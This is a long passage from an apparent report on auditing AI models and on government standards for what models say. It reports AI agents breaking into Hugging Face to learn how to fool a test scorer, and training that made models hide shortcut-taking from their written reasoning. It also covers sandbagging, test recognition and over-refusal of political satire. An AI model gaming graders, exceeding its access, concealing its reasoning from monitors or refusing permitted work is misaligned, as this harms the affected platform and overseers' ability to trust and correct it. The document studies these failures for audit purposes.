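AuditBench's results partly support both positions. The best tools were black-box, which is evidence against the idea that auditors' main problem is being unable to see inside the model. But even the best of them missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. Black-box access was therefore insufficient, as Casper and colleagues maintain, although white-box access did not solve the problem with the tools available in early 2026.

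"Black-box" also covers very different kinds of access. An ordinary chat app doesn't let users write the first words of the model's reply or send text outside the conversation format. An auditor with only the health company's app could not use any of the three most successful tools, so she would need the company's cooperation even for a black-box audit.

The case for deeper access is stronger when a model may be underperforming on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify such models. A December 2025 entry in *All Publications*, FAR.AI's research list, reports that further training reliably restored their full performance. An auditor can use this method only if she can train a copy of the model. She also risks wrongly accusing a developer, because the same training improved some models that had not been underperforming on purpose.

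White-box tools have also improved. One recent kind, called an NLA, describes a model's activations in words. One part writes the description, another tries to reconstruct the activations from it, and researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. Anthropic's researchers tested an NLA on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. They report on their interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that auditing agents with the tool were better at finding the cause of the model's misbehaviour than agents without it.

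Those agents succeeded without the training data that may have made the human teams' search so easy. One planted aim in one model is still a narrow test, but *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the tool also helped with a fault nobody planted. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it helped trace unprompted replies in Russian to badly formatted training data.

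### Working out why OpenAI's agents broke in

Outsiders have also inferred a motive in a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test.

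Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

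They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they mistakenly believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the answers. Someone who saw only the break-in would have been unlikely to guess that the agents did it because they misunderstood the scoring.

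Part of the evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks. Most agents had several motives, so these counts alone don't show which mattered most. METR's conclusion is more convincing because, before the attack, the agents had put most of their joint effort into ways to trick the scorer or hide how they got their answers.

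The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in this work. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, although all the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments.

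OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. The scope covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not how training had given them these aims. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine that question too.

The METR team also had a much easier starting point than an auditor who examines a model before release. They knew that something had gone wrong, roughly when, and which agents had taken part, while the auditor of the health assistant has no incident to explain.

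### How far to trust written reasoning

METR could infer a motive largely because the agents wrote down why they were acting. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. METR had relied on written reasoning before. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But METR also needed OpenAI's answers to a checklist to be confident enough in those results.

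Training can make written reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

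If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts as before, while seeing much less talk of cheating. In a comparable run where training did not use the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

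Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers developing tools that inspect activations directly more urgent.

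An auditor who reads in the health assistant's reasoning that it chose a brand because it was cheaper should therefore find out whether training ever rewarded or penalised its reasoning. Only the developer can tell her this, so even auditing the model's aims depends partly on auditing the developer's process.

### When a search finds nothing

How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends on how often her search would have found an aim that was there. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a hidden aim. If her methods find such aims 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance after a clean result is:

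(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) = 9.5%

With a success rate of 22.2%, as in the hardest group on AuditBench, the chance falls only to 16.3%, so she would have learned very little despite a lot of work.

Repeating the same search may not help much either, because runs that use the same tool tend to miss the same things. Ten runs that each had a 22.2% chance of success would all fail about 8% of the time if they were independent, and more often if their failures were correlated. In one set of models, the agent with only ordinary chat noticed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a tool that puts activations into words, it succeeded in 14 of 16. A second method is therefore likely to add more than another run of the first.

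The calculation also assumes, generously, that there are no false alarms. Every model on AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent would report one in a model that had none. The agent also had ten guesses, and it succeeded even if nine were wrong. A regulator with ten suspicions about the health assistant would not know which, if any, were right, and would have to investigate them all.

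A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that in the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool that puts activations into words detected signs of such recognition at rates above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in writing. The tool also detected these signs at rates of up to about 4% in ordinary use, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence that the model recognised a test.

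Lindsey also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in particular contexts. So an assistant trained to be impartial when patients ask which painkiller to buy might still put the favoured brand on every shopping list it writes.

When an audit finds no undisclosed aims, the result is more credible if the same auditors recently used the same tools to find several different aims planted in copies of the same model. It then gives some assurance about aims similar to the planted ones, but not about kinds that nobody thought to plant.

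A positive finding is much easier to check. Once the auditor suspects that the assistant favours a brand, she can ask for several hundred shopping lists, swap the brand names and prices in half of the requests, and count how often the favoured brand appears. The company can repeat the test, and the result does not depend on whether her suspicion came from a sparse autoencoder, a transcript or a guess.

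## Whether governments should judge what models say

An auditor who finds that the health assistant favours one brand of painkiller can object without taking a political side, because the company never told its patients about the preference. With much the same method, several hundred paired questions, she could also find that the assistant describes public health insurance more favourably than private insurance. But someone would then have to decide whether the assistant ought to change, and many people think the government should not make that decision.

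### The danger of an official standard

A newspaper censor has to read every article, and readers may notice a blank column or hear about a banned pamphlet. A government that sets the standard for what language models say has a much easier job. One change in training affects millions of private conversations, including those about events that happen after officials write the standard, and a person who gets a fluent answer cannot see what is missing from it.

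Officials also have an interest in models' answers, since people ask models whether the president has done a good job and whether a tax cut helped them. An agency that certified models would have a reason to prefer those whose answers favor the government, and it could justify this preference as a concern for accuracy. If the agency can test only outputs, a developer can satisfy it by filtering them, which leaves the unwelcome information in the model. An agency that audited beliefs could make the developer train that information out.

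Honest officials make mistakes too. In February 2020 American health authorities advised healthy people not to wear masks against the new coronavirus, and in early April they reversed this advice. A model that recommended masks in March would have failed a test based on the official position.

Values are even harder for governments to judge than facts, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Two doctors may agree about how closing schools affects infections and children's learning, yet disagree about whether to close them. Political philosophers call lasting disagreement among reasonable people *pluralism*, and regulators can't settle it the way they settle what a drug label says. One response is to let developers offer models with different outlooks, as newspapers do, and let people choose. This works less well if only a few companies can afford to build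 the best models, but certifying a single outlook would leave people even less choice.

### What American courts have decided

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government regulation of speech. Courts are most hostile to *viewpoint discrimination*, which means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. For example, a city may ban loudspeakers after ten at night as long as the ban doesn't apply only to the mayor's critics. If a model's answers count as protected speech, courts would almost certainly strike down a law requiring models to praise the minimum wage.

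The most important recent case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Legislators thought the platforms treated conservatives unfairly. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it chooses posts under its own rules, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of opinions. By that reasoning, a state also could not order a developer to make its model's opinions more balanced.

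The comparison depends on whether a model's replies are anybody's speech, which no high court has settled. In *Moody*, the majority left open how the law treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is expressing itself if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the replies of Character.AI's chatbots were speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court will review the question in that case. Also in 2025, another federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material, in a case about material that people had made and posted themselves.

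A developer probably has its best claim to protection when it has published a model specification and trained the model to follow it, because people have then chosen how the model should speak. Its claim is much weaker for an error like the health assistant's. No one at the company decided to tell patients that 2,000 mg is safe, so a rule against that answer would not suppress anyone's opinion.

### False statements the law already judges

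Those who favour content standards reply that courts judge the truth of statements all the time. A dealer who lies about a car's mileage can be liable for fraud, and a newspaper that falsely calls a man a murderer can be liable for defamation. A drug maker must print the right dose on the packet. Few people think these rules have made the state a censor.

Fraud requires a victim who relied on the falsehood, and defamation requires harm to someone's reputation, so neither punishes a statement merely for being false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal, because the government could not punish a lie merely for being a lie. Courts also usually judge one statement after someone has made it, and the accused can try to prove that it was true. Certifying what a model says would happen before release and cover answers the model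 has not yet given.

Even dangerous errors do not always lead to liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the encyclopedia from pilots' navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products. A health assistant sold to tell individual patients what dose to take looks more like a chart, while a general chatbot that discusses medicine among many other subjects looks more like the encyclopedia.

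The reply therefore holds for the paracetamol limit, where officials, pharmacists and manufacturers agree and a mistake can injure someone. It does not support testing whether a model's answers favour public insurance too much. Wachter and colleagues try to avoid the problem by proposing a legal duty of truthfulness that leaves no single body in charge of deciding what is true.

### What China's standard tests

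China's government tests models on political content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) sets safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

An appendix lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine kinds of discrimination follow, then five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and content too unreliable to help the user, apply to sensitive services, including medical information. Western law also covers many of the 31 risks, but the first group makes loyalty to the political system a matter of product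 safety.

To check for these risks, a provider builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for people to mark and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable on each |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
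| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any later processing, so a provider cannot meet it just by adding a filter.

A developer also cannot pass by making the model refuse to discuss politics. The model must answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. A specialised product, such as a health assistant, may leave out subjects unrelated to its purpose, such as Chinese history, but it must then refuse questions about them.

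The standard's minimum question counts put core values ahead of accuracy. Each of the eight risks to core values needs at least 50 questions, or 400 in total. That is a fifth of a 2,000-question bank, so a model that failed all of them would score about 80% at best and could not pass. Gross inaccuracy needs only 20 questions. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these, and a health assistant that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point. A careful provider could add questions about doses under other headings, such as harm to people's health, but the standard does not require this.

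Much of the assessment is still a process audit. Only two of its 22 groups of checks involve putting test questions to the service. In most of the others, assessors read policies, logs and contracts or interview staff. They check, for instance, who trained the data labelers, when and how, and whether a different person reviewed each task. Some checks do examine the training data. People must review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and find at least 96% acceptable. For the general accuracy of the model's answers, assessors only confirm that the provider's documents include requirements and technical measures to improve it.

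The output tests check a model's answers, not the information it relies on. Suppose two models both refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. One learned almost nothing about them, while the other learned a great deal and then learned to refuse. Both pass the tests, but none of the tests would reveal whether the second model uses that information in another task, such as writing a timeline of modern Chinese history for a school.

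### How filing works

The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, which is not binding in itself. It matters because of the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. These require a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The provider sends its assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can then test the model before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services.

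Developers have found the process hard to predict. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials had audited one company's model in a conference room at its office. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons. Its staff asked other companies for advice and guessed at what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

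The new standard should make this easier, because it publishes the categories and thresholds. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), which translates such documents, questions how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards in their rush to release new models. It also notes that the authorities have often delayed publishing the full texts by months.

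Chinese models tend to repeat their government's positions. The US State and Commerce Departments asked them standardized questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 were more likely than American models to support Beijing's positions, such as its claims in the South China Sea. Both models were released before the standard took effect, so it cannot have caused this, though the earlier rules may have.

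### The American rules on "woke AI"

The American government's main rules on what models say apply to the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for these models. Under *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must be nonpartisan and must not adjust its answers to favour "ideological dogmas".

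A government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. It can choose what its own leaflets say and probably how its own chatbots answer. But it cannot use its money to control what a contractor says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that American groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS did not have to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. This limit could be hard to maintain for language models, because a developer that sells one model to agencies and to the public may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone.

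The order is also less neutral than its principles, since it calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and names no right-wing ideology. The two principles can also conflict. If most of one party's voters believe something false about vaccines, a truthful model will contradict them more often than it contradicts the other party's voters, and it will look partisan if judged by counting those contradictions.

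The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to explain how to apply the order. The memo requires agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models. To judge whether a model complies, agencies must ask the vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers.

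An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, the model's standing instructions, content filters, and changes made to comply with foreign rules. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, though the memo sets no passing score for them. The memo advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible, so they will rarely be able to use a probe.

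The neutrality principle makes an exception for partisan judgements that a developer builds in intentionally, if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This makes it partly a disclosure rule, which is easier to defend than a rule about opinions. A campaign office could buy a conservative or a progressive assistant under such a rule, provided the assistant was honestly labelled.

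Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the principles but objects that the memo lets vendors assess themselves. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had contracts. User complaints may also go to the vendor, which has a reason to play them down. Hickok's organisation and others had warned OMB that xAI's Grok broke the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of arguments common in Holocaust denial. In March 2026 agencies were still expanding their use of Grok. If those examples are representative, they are strong evidence that the administration was not applying its rule evenly.

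### How agencies have applied the memo

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) followed in May with a contract clause that goes further than the memo. Contractors must test for political and demographic bias, check compliance every year, and correct any serious bias at their own expense. If they fail, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The department also expects its purchasing staff to set minimum accuracy levels, but gives no figures. The clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's facilities, including most of its national laboratories.

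One method the department recommends is the *prompt pair*. A tester asks a model for an essay in favour of a carbon tax and another against it, then compares them. If the first is long and persuasive and the second is short and full of warnings, the model is probably biased. This spares the tester from deciding who is right about the tax. But someone has to choose the pairs, and the method gives poor results when the evidence supports only one side. For example, a model should not argue as hard that vaccines cause autism as it does that they don't.

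Developers run tests of this kind themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own measure of political even-handedness (mentioned in Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). A buyer would need to know which pairs of prompts Anthropic used and how it scored them before comparing that figure with another company's.

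The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed to do its own testing. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that models followed the two principles. The June draft required them to ensure this outright. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that both drafts allowed the government to run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, and that it had to disclose a benchmark only if it used the result against the contractor.

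Secret questions have an advantage over the health company's 500 familiar ones because they are harder for a developer to train on. But they also leave developers guessing what the government considers neutral. A contractor could lose its contract over an answer about immigration without having seen the standard for judging it.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised the June draft, and one complaint was about the principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA issued the clause around 1 October, before any formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

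The administration has also objected to state laws that affect what models say. On the day OMB issued its memo, President Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to identify state laws requiring models to alter "truthful outputs". It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when such laws conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in particular. It does not cancel any state law by itself.

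Much of that order depends on what "truthful" means. Suppose a lending model gives applicants from one neighbourhood lower scores because people there defaulted more often in the past. If a state makes the lender correct for this, the administration could say that the state has kept a fact out of the model's scores. Colorado's supporters could reply that a score is a prediction about a person, and that past discrimination may have caused the defaults. The two sides could agree on every figure in the lender's records and still disagree about which score is truthful.

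### How governments already influence models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that governments influence models even before regulating them, though the case against official standards can give the opposite impression.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a large public collection of text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

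The researchers tested whether such text affects a model by training Llama 2 13B, an older open model, on more of it. After it trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government than its English answer in 75.3% of pairs. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

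The pattern also appeared outside China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Differences between languages could have other causes, such as what ordinary people write online, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models trained on. The training experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it used a small model. The commercial models were old by the time the paper appeared, but Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language.

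This is a reason for auditors to test models in more than one language. A model that calls China an autocracy in English and a democracy in Chinese does not rely consistently on either claim. By the working definition, it therefore has no belief on the matter, and an auditor would have to report both answers.

The second study, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), looked at refusals. In March 2026 researchers for the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, including China and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about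 the others, even though the researchers sent all the requests in English from Australia.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The differences between models show that developers can avoid the pattern, though a model that never refuses may cause other problems. Models' explanations for refusing were often unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Xi Jinping on the grounds that it could not make one against any political leader, then made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump.

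An auditor who counted only refusals could also wrongly conclude that a model supports the governments it declines to criticize. Llama 4 Maverick refused many requests for criticism of restrictive governments, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support one, it said no. When models advised against joining protests in such countries, they often cited the danger to the protester.

The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause. Taiwan gives reason to doubt that models simply follow local law. It protects criticism of the government, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems. Some of the Taiwan figures also need checking. Gemini 3 Flash refused a quarter of those requests according to one table, but none according to the text. The averages match the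 text if the table's rows for the Gemini and DeepSeek models were swapped by mistake.

### Feasibility and legitimacy

China's filing system is good evidence that a government can test the answers of hundreds of AI services against a written list. But a model passes by giving acceptable answers, so the system does not show that a government can audit beliefs. The American rules require more in principle, because truth-seeking sounds like a property of the model itself, but OMB left agencies to judge it mainly from documents. Neither government has tried to establish which claims a model relies on.

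A test can work well and still enforce a standard that nobody should enforce. China's thresholds are clearer than anything in OMB's memo, and a developer may prefer them to GSA's undisclosed benchmarks. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who classified harming the national image as a safety risk, and a model that helped them argue against the list of risks might fail the test. Americans can challenge their government's rules in court and elect a president who will repeal them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Even so, a president chose the two principles without a vote in Congress, and his administration decides which models break them.

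Whether a government can legitimately judge a model's answers depends heavily on the subject. A government could test whether a model gives the right dose limit for paracetamol, and patients could check the official answer against the packet and a pharmacist's advice. But people have no comparable way to check an official answer about whether the government deserves support.

Regulators can also address political influence without judging opinions. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish the requests they receive from governments to change what models say, and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. OMB's memo allows agencies to ask vendors what they changed to comply with foreign rules. These process rules would help expose deliberate interference, but not the influence of state media that a developer unknowingly collected.

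## What a content-level audit would need

A medicines regulator has an easier job than a government that wants to judge a model's politics, because hardly anyone disputes the dose on a drug label. If the regulator orders an audit of what the health assistant treats as true about over-the-counter medicines, getting a meaningful result depends largely on decisions the auditor makes before asking any questions.

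### Choosing the claims and the standard

The auditor starts with facts that could hurt someone if the assistant had them wrong. She lists 40 common medicines and takes five facts from each label: the largest single dose, the largest daily dose, the shortest gap between doses, the minimum age and the most dangerous combination with another drug. Next to each of the 200 claims, she writes the wrong versions that people are most likely to believe. She finds these in complaints, internet forums and reports from poison centres, which is how the 2,000 mg limit gets onto her list. The list will probably miss mistakes that nobody has made in public.

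The company being audited should not choose the questions. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) describes how Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, framed the questions for an outside audit of its own product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked.

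Someone also needs the authority to say which answers are right. For drug doses, the regulator can name the approved label as the standard. Labels differ between countries and change over time, so the audit report should state which country's labels the auditor used and on what date.

Labels don't settle some questions, such as how firmly the assistant should tell a worried person to see a doctor. Two pharmacists could separately mark each reply that raises such a question, with a third to settle disagreements. Disagreements may be common. Guha and colleagues refer to an experiment in which health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent, so the pharmacists should practise on sample replies and compare their marks before the audit starts.

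### Testing one claim twelve ways

For each claim, the auditor sets twelve tasks. Four are direct questions about the fact, worded differently and in more than one language. The other eight depend on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing the pill-reminder app, planning a week for the man with back pain, or estimating how many tablets a clinic should stock. Some tasks come at the end of a long conversation, and all run under the instructions the company gives the assistant in the real product.

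If a task offers a choice between two options, the auditor repeats it with the options swapped. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the order of the options affected the choices of all 18 model versions for which they had enough data. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second, so the auditor can't correct for the effect by assuming it always favours the same position.

She checks what the assistant does as well as what it writes. If it can set reminders on a patient's phone, she opens the phone and reads the reminders.

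One wrong answer could be a slip, so she needs a rule for when to conclude that the assistant relies on a false claim. She might require the same false figure to appear in at least three of the twelve tasks. If the assistant has the right limit but produces 2,000 mg by accident in 5% of tasks, she will wrongly flag it about 2% of the time. If it uses the false limit in half of the tasks, she will flag it 98% of the time, but this falls to 61% if it uses the false limit in only a quarter of them.

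These figures depend on the tasks being independent. With a 2% error rate, testing 200 claims would produce about four false alarms even if the assistant had no false beliefs. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with twelve new tasks for each claim that fails, and report only the claims that fail again.

If she has access to the model's activations, she can run a probe on thousands more claims and test the suspicious ones with the same twelve tasks.

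The auditor should also run part of the audit with the company's filters off. A filter that blocks the words "2,000 mg" may protect a patient who asks about doses, but it may not stop an app from accepting four tablets. The filtered tests show her what patients receive, and the unfiltered tests show more about what the model relies on.

### How many questions are enough

The auditor chose the twelve tasks to expose errors, so they do not measure how often the assistant endangers patients. To measure that, she needs a random sample of real requests, with names and other personal details removed.

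Suppose the regulator will accept a dangerous answer in fewer than 1% of requests. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. For 299 trials this is 4.95%, so an auditor who sees no failures in 299 can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If she wants to allow one failure, she needs 473 trials. She has to choose between these plans in advance, because adding trials after a failure until the figures look acceptable would give a bad assistant extra chances to pass.

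A score short of perfect has a margin of error. If the assistant gets 90% of 1,000 independent questions right, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points

But test writers often reach 1,000 by rewording a smaller number of questions. If the assistant gets one question about ibuprofen wrong, it will probably get some of the rewordings wrong too, so each of them adds less information than a question on a new topic. With *m* wordings per topic and a correlation of ρ between answers on the same topic, *N* questions are worth only:

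*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 topics in ten wordings each are worth about 182 independent questions, and the margin more than doubles.

| Topics | Wordings of each | Worth in independent questions | Margin at a 90% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 333 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 4.4 points |

A score for a whole field needs more topics, not more wordings of the same questions. Under the same assumption, 100 topics are never worth more than 200 independent questions, however many ways the auditor asks about them. Rewording is still useful for testing whether the assistant relies on a particular claim.

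The health company's score of 97% is less certain if its 500 questions were 50 topics in ten wordings each. By this calculation, they would be worth about 91 independent questions, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points. The true score could then be as low as 93.5%, below the pass mark of 95%. A regulator can avoid passing a model whose true score may be too low by applying the pass mark to the lower end of the range instead of to the score itself.

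The same problem can make random variation look like a change in the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Each test of a model used 5,400 requests but only 36 names, six of them French. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names more money than founders with White American names, and a year later the difference had disappeared. When Facchini treated every request as independent, the probability of a change that large arising by chance was less than 0.1%. When the analysis treated the 36 names as the independent units instead, the probability was 13%.

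### What happens when the assistant fails

The regulator should set the consequences of an audit before anyone sees the results. New York's hiring audits had little effect partly because employers could publish a bad ratio and keep using the same tool. If an audit confirmed that the health assistant had a false belief about a dangerous dose, the company might have to switch off the affected features within a day, warn the patients who used them, and correct the model before switching the features back on. A false belief about the best time of day to take a vitamin might only require a correction in the next update.

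The company should be able to point out factual errors in the auditor's draft, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but not to negotiate the verdict. After the company has corrected the model, the auditor needs new tasks, because the company will be tempted to train on the ones the model failed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases very close to a test could produce a good score without improving conduct elsewhere.

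### Why the results expire

An audit describes the model that answered on the day of the test. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the first test. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name, but its overall pattern of preferences had changed.

Every model favoured founders from elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford over founders from less famous ones, and this preference survived in their successors. Facchini does not call this unfair, since a degree may be relevant to an investor. But the preference took a different form in DeepSeek's new model, which matters for auditors.

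| Advantage of elite founders | DeepSeek-V3.1, September 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the share funded | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Difference in the average amount, funded founders only | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Difference in the average amount, all founders | €31,421 | €75,055 |

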